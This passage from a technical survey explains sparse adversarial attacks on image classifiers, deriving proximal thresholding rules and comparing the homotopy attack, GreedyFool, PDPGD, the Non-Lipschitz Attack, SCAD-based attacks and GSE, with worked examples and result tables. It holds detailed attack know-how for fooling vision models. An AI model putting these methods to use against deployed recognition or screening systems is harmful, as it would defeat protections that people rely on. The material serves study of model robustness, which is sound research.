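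The reference value is a weighted average of all the objective values so far, with older values counting less. Suppose the last three values were 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, and each weight is 0.8 times the next newer one. The average is (0.64 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.5 + 1.0) / 2.44 = 1.43. If the margin is small, a new point with an objective of 1.3 would be accepted, although it is worse than the current point. The method is called "non-monotone" because it allows such increases. A method that requires every step to lower the objective can move slowly along the bottom of a narrow curved valley.

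A safe step size depends on how quickly the gradient can change, which nobody knows exactly for a real network, so the method searches for one. It makes a first guess from how much the gradient changed between the last two points (the Barzilai-Borwein rule), then shortens the step until the objective falls enough. The step size also affects which elements join. Halving α in the example above halves the proposal to 0.1, and the change is then kept only if λ is below 0.0075 instead of 0.00875.

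Li and Lin tested nmAPG on a text-classification data set with about 21,000 variables, using logistic regression and a non-convex penalty. It took 146 iterations and 43 seconds to match the objective that an unaccelerated proximal method reached in 994 iterations and 300 seconds. Extrapolated steps passed the method's test nearly every time, but the logistic loss is convex, so they may fail more often on a neural network. Li and Lin also prove that the method approaches critical points if, among other conditions, the gradient of the loss changes at a bounded rate.

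### Lowering λ in stages

The attacker still has to choose λ. If λ is too high, the attack changes nothing, and if it is too low, the attack changes far too many elements. A homotopy method, also called a continuation method, starts with a high λ and lowers it in stages. Each stage begins from the previous stage's sparse result, which is a good starting point. *A Proximal-Gradient Homotopy Method for the Sparse Least-Squares Problem* (2012) does this for the ℓ1 penalty, multiplying λ by a fixed factor each time and solving the intermediate stages only roughly.

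To find the first λ, Zhu and colleagues start from an unchanged image and raise λ in coarse steps until a single iteration of nmAPG changes nothing. They then lower it in finer steps until the first element changes, and multiply the result by a tuning constant. If three separate elements had the proposed changes (0.2, 0.1, 0.02) from the group example, the search would end with λ just below 0.00875.

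In the least-squares problem the loss is convex, but in a network a small drop in λ can suddenly admit thousands of elements. Zhu and colleagues added two controls to prevent this. One round of the attack goes as follows:

1. Run nmAPG at the current λ for a fixed number of iterations. If the round began with r changed elements, keep only the r + m largest changes after each iteration, so that at most m elements can join.
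2. Stop if the model now gives the wanted wrong answer.
3. Otherwise, compute the average size of the non-zero changes. If it is well below the cap, allow fewer new elements in the next round and push the existing changes further.
4. Lower λ by a constant factor and start the next round.

The test in step 3 compares the average change with γε, where γ is a constant below 1. For example, with γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, 100 changes with a total size of 3 would fail, because their average of 0.03 is below 0.04. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a sign that the attack is stuck in a poor local minimum, where it changes new elements even though it could still change the old ones further.

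The push is ordinary gradient descent on the loss plus a very small size penalty. It acts only on elements that have already changed, so it can strengthen the attack without raising the count. The number of descent steps is proportional to the number of changed elements, since the aim is only a rough improvement.

These controls add several settings to tune. In the notes to their code, Zhu and colleagues advise adjusting them until the average change is close to the cap, and recommend a larger m when the cap is low.

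### GreedyFool

The strongest competing attack in the 2021 tests was *GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which uses no penalty. It adds pixels until the attack works, then removes those that aren't needed.

In the adding stage, GreedyFool computes the gradient of the margin at the current image and selects the pixels where the gradient is largest. It then moves all the pixels selected so far along the gradient, clips them to the cap, and repeats. In the removal stage, it resets the pixel with the smallest change and tries the remaining perturbation at a range of strengths. If any of these still fools the model, the pixel stays reset. Otherwise, GreedyFool marks it as necessary and moves on to the pixel with the next smallest change.

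A "distortion map" also steers the adding stage away from pixels where changes would be easy to notice. One network produces the map, while a second is trained to distinguish clean images from images with noise added where the map allows it. By default, GreedyFool never changes the 30% of pixels with the highest predicted visibility. This restriction makes the attack less sparse. On ImageNet, with changes capped at 10 steps out of 255, the adding stage alone changed 537 pixels on average, and the removal stage reduced this to 427. Using the map with both stages raised the average to 552.

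With no cap, GreedyFool changed a median of 27 pixels on ImageNet, compared with 80.5 for SparseFool, an earlier attack that approximates the network's decision boundary by a flat surface. But GreedyFool's adding stage can't undo a poor early choice. The homotopy attack can drop an element in any iteration if the estimated saving falls below λ, but it stops at the first success and has no final clean-up like GreedyFool's removal stage.

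### Results in 2021

For targeted attacks, Zhu and colleagues followed the set-up of the StrAttack experiments, with nine target labels per image. The untargeted tests used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images. The models were a small CIFAR-10 network with 80% accuracy and Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier. Besides GreedyFool and StrAttack, they ran SAPF, a 2020 attack that writes each change as an on-off switch multiplied by a size and optimises both with ADMM. Every attack succeeded on every image, with these average numbers of changed elements:

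| Attack | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNet, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | ImageNet, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrAttack | 546 | 55,410 | not tested | not tested |
| SAPF | 518 | 54,743 | 352 | 2,063 |
| GreedyFool | 289 | 10,837 | 116 | 1,128 |
| Homotopy attack | 165 | 2,706 | 72 | 387 |

In the targeted tests, the homotopy attack changed 43% fewer elements than GreedyFool on CIFAR-10 and 75% fewer on ImageNet, at the same average peak change of 0.049. It also changed the fewest elements for both the easiest and the hardest of the nine target labels. Each CIFAR-10 attack took 23 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for GreedyFool.

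The baselines seem to have run properly, since StrAttack's counts are close to those Xu and colleagues reported. Zhu and colleagues say StrAttack has no control over the peak change, although its objective includes a limit. They did, however, tune it so that the average peak was close to 0.05.

The unit of counting matters more, because GreedyFool selects whole pixels while the homotopy attack penalises elements individually. GreedyFool's 289 elements on CIFAR-10 may lie in only about 96 pixels, while the homotopy attack's 165 elements could lie in anything from 55 to 165. GreedyFool may therefore have been the sparser attack on CIFAR-10 when counted in pixels. In the targeted ImageNet test, the homotopy attack is sparser in either unit, because GreedyFool's 10,837 elements need at least 3,612 pixels and the homotopy attack changed at most 2,706. Part of the remaining gap could be due to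 the distortion map, if these runs used it.

On a more accurate CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18 with 93% accuracy, the homotopy attack needed to change 74 elements for an untargeted attack, while GreedyFool needed to change 192. GreedyFool's count was two thirds higher than on the smaller network, and the homotopy attack's was almost the same. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the homotopy attack's advantage grows as networks get stronger, but two networks, neither adversarially trained, are weak evidence for a trend.

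Another experiment removed parts of the method. It used targeted attacks again, with slightly different averages for the full version:

| Version | CIFAR-10 elements | ImageNet elements |
|---|---|---|
| nmAPG with a binary search for λ | 283 | 13,582 |
| λ lowered in stages, without the two controls | 223 | 16,343 |
| Full homotopy attack | 168 | 2,889 |

Lowering λ in stages, the idea that gives the attack its name, improved results on CIFAR-10 but worsened them on ImageNet. Without the push and the limit on new elements, the attack would have done worse than GreedyFool on ImageNet. The experiment removed the two together, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

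These results date from 2021. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, from November 2026, lists GreedyFool among the early greedy methods and compares its own attack with newer attacks.

### Results for groups

The group version changed an average of 5.5 out of 80 groups on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 out of 423 on ImageNet, again with a 100% success rate. Zhu and colleagues did not compare it with another group attack. When Heshmati and colleagues reran it on CIFAR-10 in 2025, it succeeded in only 63% of untargeted attacks and 51% of attacks targeting the least likely label.

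Although the group version changed few groups, it changed 502 elements on CIFAR-10 and 7,711 on ImageNet, roughly three times as many as the element version in both cases. This is expected, because the penalty does not increase when more elements change within a group that has already been changed.

The groups must also have differed in size. If 80 groups share the 3,072 elements of a CIFAR-10 image, they hold 38 each on average, yet the attack changed about 91 elements for every group it touched. The penalty adds the same λ for every group changed, whatever its size, so the attack can change more elements for the same penalty by choosing large groups. An attacker who wants to confine the changes to a small area would need groups of equal size, or a penalty that increases with group size.

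## The half-quasinorm penalty and the attacks that use it

The half-quasinorm penalty, the sum of the square roots of the absolute changes, lies between the count of nonzero changes and the ℓ1 norm. Its penalty for a change of 1 is about 32 times its penalty for a change of 0.001. This ratio is 1 for the count and 1,000 for the ℓ1 norm. Unlike the count, the half-quasinorm has no jump at zero.

### Between the ℓ1 norm and the count

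The slope of √δ is 1/(2√δ), which is 5 at δ = 0.01 and 0.5 at δ = 1. Increasing δ from 0 to 0.01 therefore adds 0.1 to the penalty, while increasing it from 0.81 to 0.82 adds 0.0055.

The penalty's slope grows without limit near zero, so zero is a local minimum however steeply the loss falls. Suppose the loss falls by 3 for every unit by which an element changes, and λ = 1. A change of 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.03 but adds 0.1 to the penalty, so the total rises. A change of 0.25 lowers the loss by 0.75 and adds 0.5 to the penalty, so the total falls. An algorithm that moves in tiny steps from zero would never find the larger change, but the proximal step can, because it compares zero with values some distance away.

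### Deriving the proximal step

As with soft thresholding, one can treat each entry v separately and look for the u that minimises ½(u − v)² + τ√|u|, where τ = αλ. Take v to be positive, since the negative case is its mirror image. For positive u, the slope is zero when

u − v + τ/(2√u) = 0

Writing s for √u and multiplying by s gives a cubic equation:

s³ − vs + τ/2 = 0

If v is below 3(τ/4)^(2/3), the cubic has no positive root and the minimum is at u = 0. Above that value it has two, and the larger one is a local minimum. The identity 4cos³θ − 3cos θ = cos 3θ leads to a formula for it. Substituting s = 2√(v/3)·cos θ turns the cubic into cos 3θ = −(τ/4)(v/3)^(−3/2), and squaring the larger root gives

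u = (2v/3)·(1 + cos(2π/3 − 2φ/3)), with φ = arccos((τ/4)(v/3)^(−3/2))

For τ = 1 and v = 2, φ is about 1.09 and u is about 1.61.

This local minimum may still be worse than u = 0, where the objective is v²/2. It is better if ½u² − uv + τ√u is negative. Dividing by s and using the cubic to replace vs with s³ + τ/2 reduces this expression to (τ − s³)/2. The local minimum is therefore better exactly when s³ > τ, or equivalently u > τ^(2/3). When the two are equally good, the cubic gives v = τ^(2/3) + ½τ^(2/3) = 1.5τ^(2/3).

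The operator therefore sets every entry up to 1.5τ^(2/3) to zero. Just above that threshold, the output jumps to τ^(2/3), two thirds of the input, so the operator never returns a value between zero and τ^(2/3).

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *L1/2 Regularization*, give the same operator and the same lower bound on surviving values. Their objective omits the factor ½, so the product λμ in their formulas equals 2τ here. Substituting τ for λμ makes the threshold 37% too low.

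### Soft, half and hard thresholding compared

The table applies the three rules with τ = 1, which is the same as λ = 1 with a step size of 1. The inputs are larger than any pixel change so that the differences are easy to see.

| Input | Soft (ℓ1 norm) | Half (half-quasinorm) | Hard (count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.13 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.61 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.77 | 5 |
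| Threshold | 1 | 1.5 | 1.41 |

Soft thresholding keeps all four inputs nonzero but shrinks each by 1. Hard thresholding sets the smallest to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Half thresholding also sets the smallest to zero, and it shrinks the others, with larger inputs shrinking less. An input of 1.6 shrinks by 0.47, and an input of 5 shrinks by 0.23.

The order of the thresholds depends on τ. At τ = 0.01, which suits pixel values better, the thresholds are 0.01 for soft, 0.07 for half and 0.14 for hard, so half thresholding removes fewer entries than hard thresholding. Since an attacker tunes λ anyway, it is fairer to compare the rules at equal thresholds. In the first section's example, a gradient step proposed the changes (0.5, 0.08, −0.4), and soft thresholding with a threshold of 0.1 returned (0.4, 0, −0.3). With λ set to give the same threshold, half thresholding returns (0.49,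 0, −0.39) and hard thresholding returns (0.5, 0, −0.4). All three results are equally sparse after this one step, but soft thresholding, the rule for the ℓ1 penalty, has shrunk the two useful changes the most.

Repeating a gradient step followed by one of these rules gives the iterative soft, half and hard thresholding algorithms, which *ℓ1-2 Regularization for Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes as the same proximal gradient method with different penalties. They differ in when they start to perturb an unchanged element. Soft thresholding does so if the loss gradient for that element exceeds λ, whatever the step size α. With half thresholding, the gradient must exceed 1.5λ^(2/3)/α^(1/3), so cutting the step size to an eighth doubles the gradient required. An attack with very small steps may therefore look sparse only because the gradients are too small to add new elements to the perturbation.

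Other values of p give similar rules. By the same argument as above, an entry just over the threshold keeps a share 2(1 − p)/(2 − p) of its value. That share is 1 for the count, two thirds for p = 1/2, a half for p = 2/3 and zero for the ℓ1 norm. For most p, a computer has to find the surviving value numerically. *Minimization of Transformed L1 Penalty* (2014) notes that closed formulas, based on Cardano's solution of the cubic, are known for p = 1/2 and p = 2/3. Having a closed formula is one reason p = 1/2 is popular. As another reason, Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier study that found p = 1/2 to be representative of the whole range between 0 and 1.

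### PDPGD

A half-quasinorm attack still needs a value for the weight λ. Carlini and Wagner's attack runs a full optimisation for each value it tries. *PDPGD* (primal-dual proximal gradient descent; Matyasko and Chau, 2021) instead adjusts the weight during a single run.

They describe the attack as a game between two players. One player chooses the perturbation, and wants a low value of the loss plus the weighted penalty. The other sets the weights, and looks only at whether the model currently makes a mistake. One iteration goes as follows:

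1. Take a gradient step on the loss, which is log(1 + e^m) for a margin m.
2. Apply the proximal operator of the penalty, then clip the altered image to the range from 0 to 1.
3. If the model is still right, shift weight from the penalty to the loss. If it is wrong, shift weight back to the penalty.
4. If the model is wrong and this perturbation is the smallest so far, store it.

Step 3 multiplies the weights rather than adding to them, which keeps them positive. If each failure raised the weight on the loss by 10%, seven failures in a row would almost double it. More weight on the loss lowers the threshold in step 2, so more pixels can join the perturbation. After a success the threshold rises again and weak pixels drop out. The homotopy attack, by contrast, only lowers λ and stops at the first success.

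For the penalty, Matyasko and Chau use the count, the ℓ1 norm, or the ℓp penalty with p = 1/2 or 2/3. On colour images they want to count pixels, so they need an operator that keeps or drops a pixel's three values together. Theirs uses the largest of the three, so with the count, a pixel survives if its largest change exceeds √(2τ). The exact proximal operator for the number of changed pixels instead compares the pixel's Euclidean length with √(2τ), as the homotopy attack's group rule does without a cap. If √(2τ) is 0.1, a pixel with proposed changes (0.08, 0.08, 0.08) has length 0.14 and should stay, but the published rule removes it. The rule therefore favours changes in a single colour over changes in brightness, which move all three colours together.

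For p = 1/2, the attack applies half thresholding to the largest value and resets the other two only if the largest becomes zero. With a threshold of 0.1, the pixel (0.3, 0.05, 0.02) becomes (0.28, 0.05, 0.02). An exact operator also exists for p = 1/2 if the penalty is the square root of each pixel's length. It applies half thresholding to the length and keeps the direction, by the same reasoning as for group soft thresholding.

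Matyasko and Chau ran 500 iterations from random starting points, with up to 100 restarts, and then refined the best result for another 500. On the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR-10, every attack in this table always succeeded, with these average numbers of changed pixels:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained against small peak changes | Trained against small Euclidean changes |
|---|---|---|---|
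| SparseFool | 17.7 | 9.1 | 27.5 |
| Brendel-Bethge attack | 6.8 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Croce and Hein's coordinate search | 4.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| PDPGD, 10 restarts | 3.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| PDPGD, 100 restarts | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

With ten restarts, PDPGD took 1,316 seconds for the 1,000 images, while the coordinate search took 23,603. On an ordinary network for a reduced version of ImageNet, ten restarts brought the average down to 19 pixels, compared with 34 for the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

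PDPGD is weaker at the smallest budgets than the averages suggest. When an attack could change only one pixel, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 67.2% against PDPGD with 100 restarts, but only 56.5% against the coordinate search, which uses no gradients. PDPGD therefore missed a successful one-pixel attack on at least 107 of the 1,000 images. At five pixels, PDPGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 7.1%, compared with 27.7% for the coordinate search. The one-pixel result fits the earlier finding that gradients poorly predict the effect of a large change to one pixel.

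The results also don't show which penalty works best, because Matyasko and Chau don't report the count and its relaxations separately. PDPGD's success may be due more to the moving weight and the restarts than to the choice of p. Cinà and colleagues later used PDPGD as a baseline for σ-zero.

### The Non-Lipschitz Attack

*Non-Lipschitz Attack* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2023) also penalises Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ with p between 0 and 1. The name refers to the penalty's slope, which grows without limit near zero (a function is Lipschitz if its slope stays below some fixed number). The paper uses this property to prove a lower bound on the size of the non-zero entries of a solution.

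It is easy to see why such a bound exists. At a local minimum, the pull of the loss on a changed element must balance the slope of the penalty:

|∂L/∂δᵢ| = λp|δᵢ|^(p − 1)

The right side grows without limit as δᵢ approaches zero, while the left side can't exceed the steepest gradient that the network produces. If G is an upper limit on that gradient, then

|δᵢ| ≥ (λp/G)^(1/(1 − p))

For p = 1/2 the bound is (λ/(2G))². With λ = 0.2 and G = 0.5, it equals 0.04, or about ten steps on the 0-to-255 scale, so at a local minimum each element changes by at least 0.04 or not at all.

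The bound still holds when pixel values are limited to a range. If a changed element sits at the edge of its range at a local minimum, increasing the change must lower the loss at least as fast as it raises the penalty, which gives the same bound. In the example, no local minimum can brighten an element whose value is 0.98, because the largest possible increase, 0.02, is below the bound. The ℓ1 norm gives no such bound. The slope of its penalty is λ whatever the size of the change, so the slope of the loss can balance it at any size.

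The bound limits how small a change can be but not the number of changes. It holds at poor local minima as well as good ones, so it doesn't show that an attack has found a good solution. G is also hard to know for a real network, and a cautious estimate makes the bound tiny. With G = 50, the same λ gives a bound of 0.000004.

Lin and colleagues also derive support inclusion from the bound, meaning that each new support (the set of changed positions) lies inside the previous one. One way to get this is to replace the penalty in each round by its tangent at the current perturbation, which turns it into an ℓ1 norm with a separate weight for each element. Suppose the current changes are 0.25 and 0.01, with p = 1/2 and λ = 0.02. The weights are the tangent slopes, 0.02 and 0.1. If shrinking either change raises the loss by 0.04 per unit, that is more than the penalty saved on the first change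 but less than the penalty saved on the second, so only the second shrinks to zero. Its weight then becomes infinite, so it stays at zero in every later round.

An algorithm built this way starts with many changed elements and only ever removes some. The problem gets smaller each round, and the support must eventually stop changing because it can shrink only finitely many times. Lin and colleagues combine this shrinking with a thresholding step and solve the problem within each round by ADMM. The drawback is that the algorithm cannot restore an element it was wrong to remove early on, which is the reverse of the drawback in GreedyFool's adding stage.

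The attack succeeded every time in almost all the settings Lin and colleagues tried. On average it changed roughly 14% fewer pixels than FMN-ℓ0, the version of the fast minimum-norm attack that minimises the count. A relaxation can therefore do better than an attack that targets the count directly. But the two attacks use different algorithms as well as different penalties, so the 14% does not measure the contribution of p.

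### SCAD and the gradual sparse attack

The half-quasinorm penalty keeps growing slowly with the size of a change, so it always shrinks the nonzero changes a little. The smoothly clipped absolute deviation (SCAD) penalty stops growing once a change is large enough. Its slope equals that of an ℓ1 penalty for changes up to a threshold t, then falls linearly to zero at a·t, where a is a constant that statisticians usually set to 3.7. The minimax concave penalty mentioned earlier is similar, but its slope starts to fall as soon as the change exceeds zero.

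With t = 1 and a step size of 1, the proximal operator of SCAD agrees with soft thresholding up to an input of 2, turning 1.4 into 0.4 and 2 into 1. Between 2 and 3.7 it shrinks inputs by progressively less, turning 3 into 2.59. It leaves every input above 3.7 unchanged, as the proximal operator of the count does for large inputs. The output has no jump, so an input of 1.05 becomes 0.05. SCAD can therefore leave very small nonzero changes, which half thresholding at a fixed τ cannot do.

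Amini and colleagues used SCAD in their gradual sparse attack of 2024, along with the ℓ1 norm and the count. As Heshmati and colleagues describe it, the attack starts from a dense perturbation and gradually makes it sparse with proximal steps. The homotopy attack instead starts from an unchanged image and adds more and more changes. A dense start helps with non-convex penalties because no element begins at zero, where the penalty could trap it. But the starting perturbation may rely on many faint changes working together, and a few strong changes might work best in other places.

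Heshmati and colleagues say the attack gets better results than its rivals when sparsity is counted by element, though Amini is also an author of their paper. The attack has no version for pixels or groups, which is one reason they developed ATOS.

### Where small non-zero changes come from

The exact proximal step for the half-quasinorm penalty sets small entries to exactly zero, and every entry it leaves nonzero has magnitude at least τ^(2/3). For τ = 0.01, this minimum is 0.046, or about 12 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The step therefore does not produce the many tiny changes, each still counted as one, that are a common objection to replacing the count with a relaxation. If an attack leaves changes smaller than the minimum, they must come from another part of the algorithm.

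Clipping is one possible source. PDPGD applies the proximal operator first and then clips the result to the range of pixel values. For example, if an element has the value 0.99, τ is 0.01, and the gradient step would brighten it by 0.075, half thresholding returns a change of 0.053, which clipping cuts to 0.01. An operator that included the range constraint would have returned zero, because a change of 0.01 adds 0.001 to the penalty and reduces the squared-distance term by only 0.0007. The homotopy attack avoids the problem by comparing zero with the best permitted value.

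Momentum can also undo the thresholding, depending on where it is applied. Li and Lin's method extrapolates before the proximal step, so its output has always been thresholded. The GSE attack of Sadiku and colleagues instead combines the last two thresholded perturbations after the step. In the third iteration, their formula gives the new perturbation a weight of 1.28 and the old one a weight of −0.28. An element that has just gone from 0.05 to zero then becomes −0.014, which is nonzero and in the wrong direction. GSE's second stage, which reduces the size of the changes, has no thresholding.

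With ADMM, whether the perturbation has exact zeros depends on which array the program returns. The copy that passes through the proximal operator contains exact zeros, but the shared version, which the gradient of the loss also changes, generally does not. The two agree only in the limit. The thresholding step in the Non-Lipschitz Attack would remove the small nonzero entries left in the shared version.

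A shrinking step size also weakens the guarantee, but this effect is easier to miss. PDPGD reduces its step size to a hundredth of the initial value over a run. If λ stays the same, the smallest nonzero value that half thresholding can return falls by a factor of about 22, from 0.046 to 0.002 in the example above. The lower value is about half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. The bound from the balance of slopes doesn't depend on the step size, but it applies only at a local minimum, and an attack that stops after a fixed number of iterations may not have reached one.

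Some small changes do no harm if sparsity is counted in pixels. In PDPGD's pixel (0.28, 0.05, 0.02), the last two changes triple the number of changed elements but don't increase the number of changed pixels. Saving the image with whole-number colour values from 0 to 255 also removes every change smaller than half a step. Heshmati and colleagues round this way at the end of their attack. Rounding also shifts the remaining changes slightly, so the attacker has to run the model on the rounded image to know whether the attack still works.

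## GSE: choosing regions, then reducing the change

The half-quasinorm penalty treats each element separately, so 20 changed pixels incur the same penalty whether they are in one corner of an image or scattered across it. GSE ("group-wise sparse and explainable") keeps this penalty but gives each pixel its own weight λ. In the ICLR 2025 version, Sadiku and colleagues lower λ near pixels that have already changed and raise it everywhere else, so new changes tend to appear next to old ones. After a fixed number of iterations, the attack stops choosing pixels and begins a second phase, which reduces the Euclidean size of the change within the chosen ones.

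StrAttack and the group version of the homotopy attack need their groups defined in advance. Zhu and colleagues, for example, used SLIC, an algorithm that divides an image into patches of similar colour. GSE needs no such division, and its regions can take any shape.

### Phase one: a weight for every pixel

All pixels start with the same λ, and the perturbation starts at zero. One iteration of phase one goes as follows:

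1. Take a gradient step on the loss plus μ‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean size of the perturbation and μ is a fixed weight.
2. Apply half thresholding to each element, using the λ of its own pixel.
3. Add momentum by moving a little further in the direction of the last move.
4. Make a mask that has a 1 for every changed pixel and a 0 for every other pixel.
5. Blur the mask, which replaces each value with a weighted average M of the values around it. The nearest pixels get the most weight.
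6. Where M is above zero, divide λ by 1 + M. Everywhere else, divide λ by a constant q, which is at most 1. If q is below 1, this raises λ.

*Group-wise Sparse and Explainable Adversarial Attacks* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, sets the blur to 5 × 5 pixels. For a simpler example, suppose a 3 × 3 blur gives a weight of 1/4 to the central pixel, 1/8 to each pixel that shares an edge with it and 1/16 to each diagonal neighbour. Only one pixel changes, in the first iteration, and it stays changed. For CIFAR-10, q is 0.25. The table shows λ as a multiple of its starting value, along with the half-thresholding threshold, which grows with λ^(2/3).

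| Position | M | λ after 1 iteration | λ after 10 | Threshold after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The changed pixel | 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Beside it | 1/8 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Diagonal to it | 1/16 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Anywhere else | 0 | 4 | 1,048,576 | 10,321 |

After ten iterations, the gradient needed to add a pixel beside the changed one to the perturbation is less than half what it was at the start. A pixel further away needs about 10,000 times as much, so it has no realistic chance of being added. λ also falls faster in large regions than in small ones. If a pixel and all eight of its neighbours have changed, M is 1 and λ halves in every iteration.

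The penalty acts on single elements, and only the changing weights produce the groups. Phase one therefore doesn't minimise any fixed function, and Sadiku and colleagues call it a heuristic. The weights also depend on which region changes first. If two regions would serve the attack equally well, λ falls in the one changed first and rises sharply in the other, regardless of later gradients. Like GreedyFool's adding stage, phase one has trouble correcting a poor early choice.

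### Which pixels reach phase two

A pixel enters phase two only if its λ ends below its starting value. Under this rule, the 30 iterations of phase one on CIFAR-10 leave little time for exploring. An iteration far from any change multiplies λ by four, while an iteration near one can at best halve it. A pixel that spends ten iterations far away would need more than 20 halvings to qualify, but only 20 iterations remain. If λ instead falls by a fifth in each nearby iteration, as it does for the changed pixel in the example, the pixel can spend at most four iterations far from a change. The first few iterations therefore largely determine where a CIFAR-10 attack takes place.

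On ImageNet, q is 0.9 and phase one lasts 50 iterations. The weight λ of a distant pixel therefore rises by only 11% per iteration, and a pixel could be far from any change for 33 of the 50 iterations and still qualify. This lets regions appear and grow for most of phase one.

A pixel that phase one leaves unchanged can still qualify if it is near a changed pixel. With a 5 × 5 blur, a single pixel that stays changed throughout phase one lowers λ in the whole square around it, so phase two may change all 25 pixels in that square. The rule applies to whole pixels, so phase two can change all three colour values of a pixel even if phase one changed only its red value.

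### How high λ can start

If λ starts too high, half thresholding removes every proposed change and the perturbation never leaves zero. The limit follows from the threshold of 1.5τ^(2/3) with τ = αλ. Let G be the size of the largest entry in the loss gradient at the unchanged image. The Euclidean penalty has no gradient at zero, and it is natural to treat it as zero there. The first gradient step then proposes a change of αG for the element with the largest gradient, and the element keeps its change if

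αG > 1.5(αλ)^(2/3)

Dividing by 1.5 and raising both sides to the power 1.5 gives (αG/1.5)^1.5 > αλ. Dividing by α gives the limit:

λ < √α·(G/1.5)^1.5

With the CIFAR-10 step size of 0.005 and a largest gradient entry of 6, the limit on λ is 0.0707 × 8 = 0.57. At this limit, the proposed change and the threshold are both 0.03. When λ is just below the limit, the element with the largest gradient entry changes by 0.02, or about five levels on the 0-to-255 scale, because half thresholding returns two thirds of an input at the threshold.

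A lower λ lets more elements change. Dividing λ by eight divides the threshold by four, so every element with a gradient above 1.5 would change in the first step. Sadiku and colleagues look for the limit with a section search, which repeatedly narrows an interval of candidate values, although the formula gives the limit from a single gradient. They then run a second search for a λ at which the attack succeeds.

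### Nesterov acceleration

The momentum in both phases comes from a method that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983 for convex problems. Let u be the result of the latest gradient step, after thresholding if the attack is in phase one, and let u′ be the result of the step before. The next perturbation is

new δ = u + b(u − u′)

The factor b follows a fixed schedule. It is computed from a sequence that starts at t₁ = 1 and continues with tₖ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4tₖ²))/2. At iteration k, b is (tₖ − 1)/tₖ₊₁. The first values of b are 0, 0.28, 0.43 and 0.53, and by the 30th iteration b is about 0.91.

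On a steady slope, the steps get longer. If every gradient step covers a distance of 1, ten plain steps cover 10, while ten accelerated steps cover about 20. The last accelerated step is more than three times as long as the first. When the slope turns, the momentum can carry the perturbation past the low point. Li and Lin's method guards against this by checking each extrapolated step. Sadiku and colleagues cite that method as a basis for GSE, but GSE extrapolates without the check.

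The published schedule appears to start one place too early, at b = −1. The formula then gives new δ = u′, so the perturbation stays at zero after the first step. Because the mask is still empty, step 6 quadruples λ at every pixel on CIFAR-10. An attacker following the formula literally would need a starting λ below a quarter of the limit above. The second search could find one, so the attack need not fail. Starting the schedule at b = 0 removes the problem.

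Momentum also affects the mask. GSE builds the mask after the extrapolation, which makes some of the values that thresholding set to zero nonzero again. A pixel that thresholding has just reset can therefore count as changed for one more iteration, which lowers λ around it once more.

### Phase two: spreading the change within the region

Phase two drops the half-quasinorm penalty and solves

minimise L(x + δ) + μ‖δ‖, changing only the chosen pixels

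Each iteration takes a gradient step, applies the momentum and sets every element outside the chosen pixels back to zero. Setting these elements to zero is the projection in "projected Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent". Sadiku and colleagues argue that phase two converges just as the method does without the restriction.

Like the squared-size term in StrAttack, the Euclidean penalty favours many small changes over a few large ones. GSE fixes the region in phase one, so the changes can't spread beyond it.

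GSE does tend to change every pixel in the region, however. The slope of the penalty for a single element is μδᵢ/‖δ‖, which is zero for an unchanged element as long as other elements have changed. Even a slight gradient in the loss is then enough to change it. With a 5 × 5 blur, one region well inside the image should therefore have at least about 25 changed pixels. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where GSE changed an average of 41.7 pixels in 1.66 clusters, or about 25 pixels per cluster. GSE is not designed to find the fewest pixels, and PDPGD needed about three on another ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

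At a minimum in phase two, the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel for every chosen element. The changes are then proportional to the entries of the loss gradient, and the part of that gradient inside the region has Euclidean length μ. This condition can hold even when the model makes no mistake, so the search over λ has to ensure that it makes one. Lowering λ helps by allowing phase two to change more pixels.

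Neither phase, as published, keeps the altered pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker has to clip the image afterwards, which could weaken a perturbation that relies on very bright or very dark pixels.

### How GSE performed

Sadiku and colleagues chose the settings with a grid search that minimised the number of changed pixels plus the number of clusters, subject to a success rate of 100%.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
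|---|---|---|
| Step size α | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Weight μ of the Euclidean penalty | 1 | 0.1 |
| Constant q | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Iterations in phase one | 30 | 50 |
| Iterations in phase two | 170 | 150 |

The main comparisons were with StrAttack and the Frank-Wolfe attack of Kazemi and colleagues, which also ran for 200 iterations. StrAttack used the settings its own paper recommends, and the Frank-Wolfe attack used a fixed budget of 5. This gave GSE an advantage, since it was the only one of the three tuned for the measures in the comparison.

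The untargeted tests used 10,000 images from each data set. ResNet20 and ResNet50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Network | Attack | Success rate | Changed pixels | Clusters | Touched windows | Euclidean size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) | GSE | 100% | 41.7 | 1.66 | 177 | 0.80 |
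| ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) | StrAttack | 100% | 118 | 7.50 | 428 | 1.02 |
| ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) | Frank-Wolfe | 94.6% | 460 | 1.99 | 594 | 2.01 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | GSE | 100% | 1,629 | 8.42 | 3,428 | 1.50 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | StrAttack | 100% | 7,265 | 15.3 | 11,693 | 2.31 |
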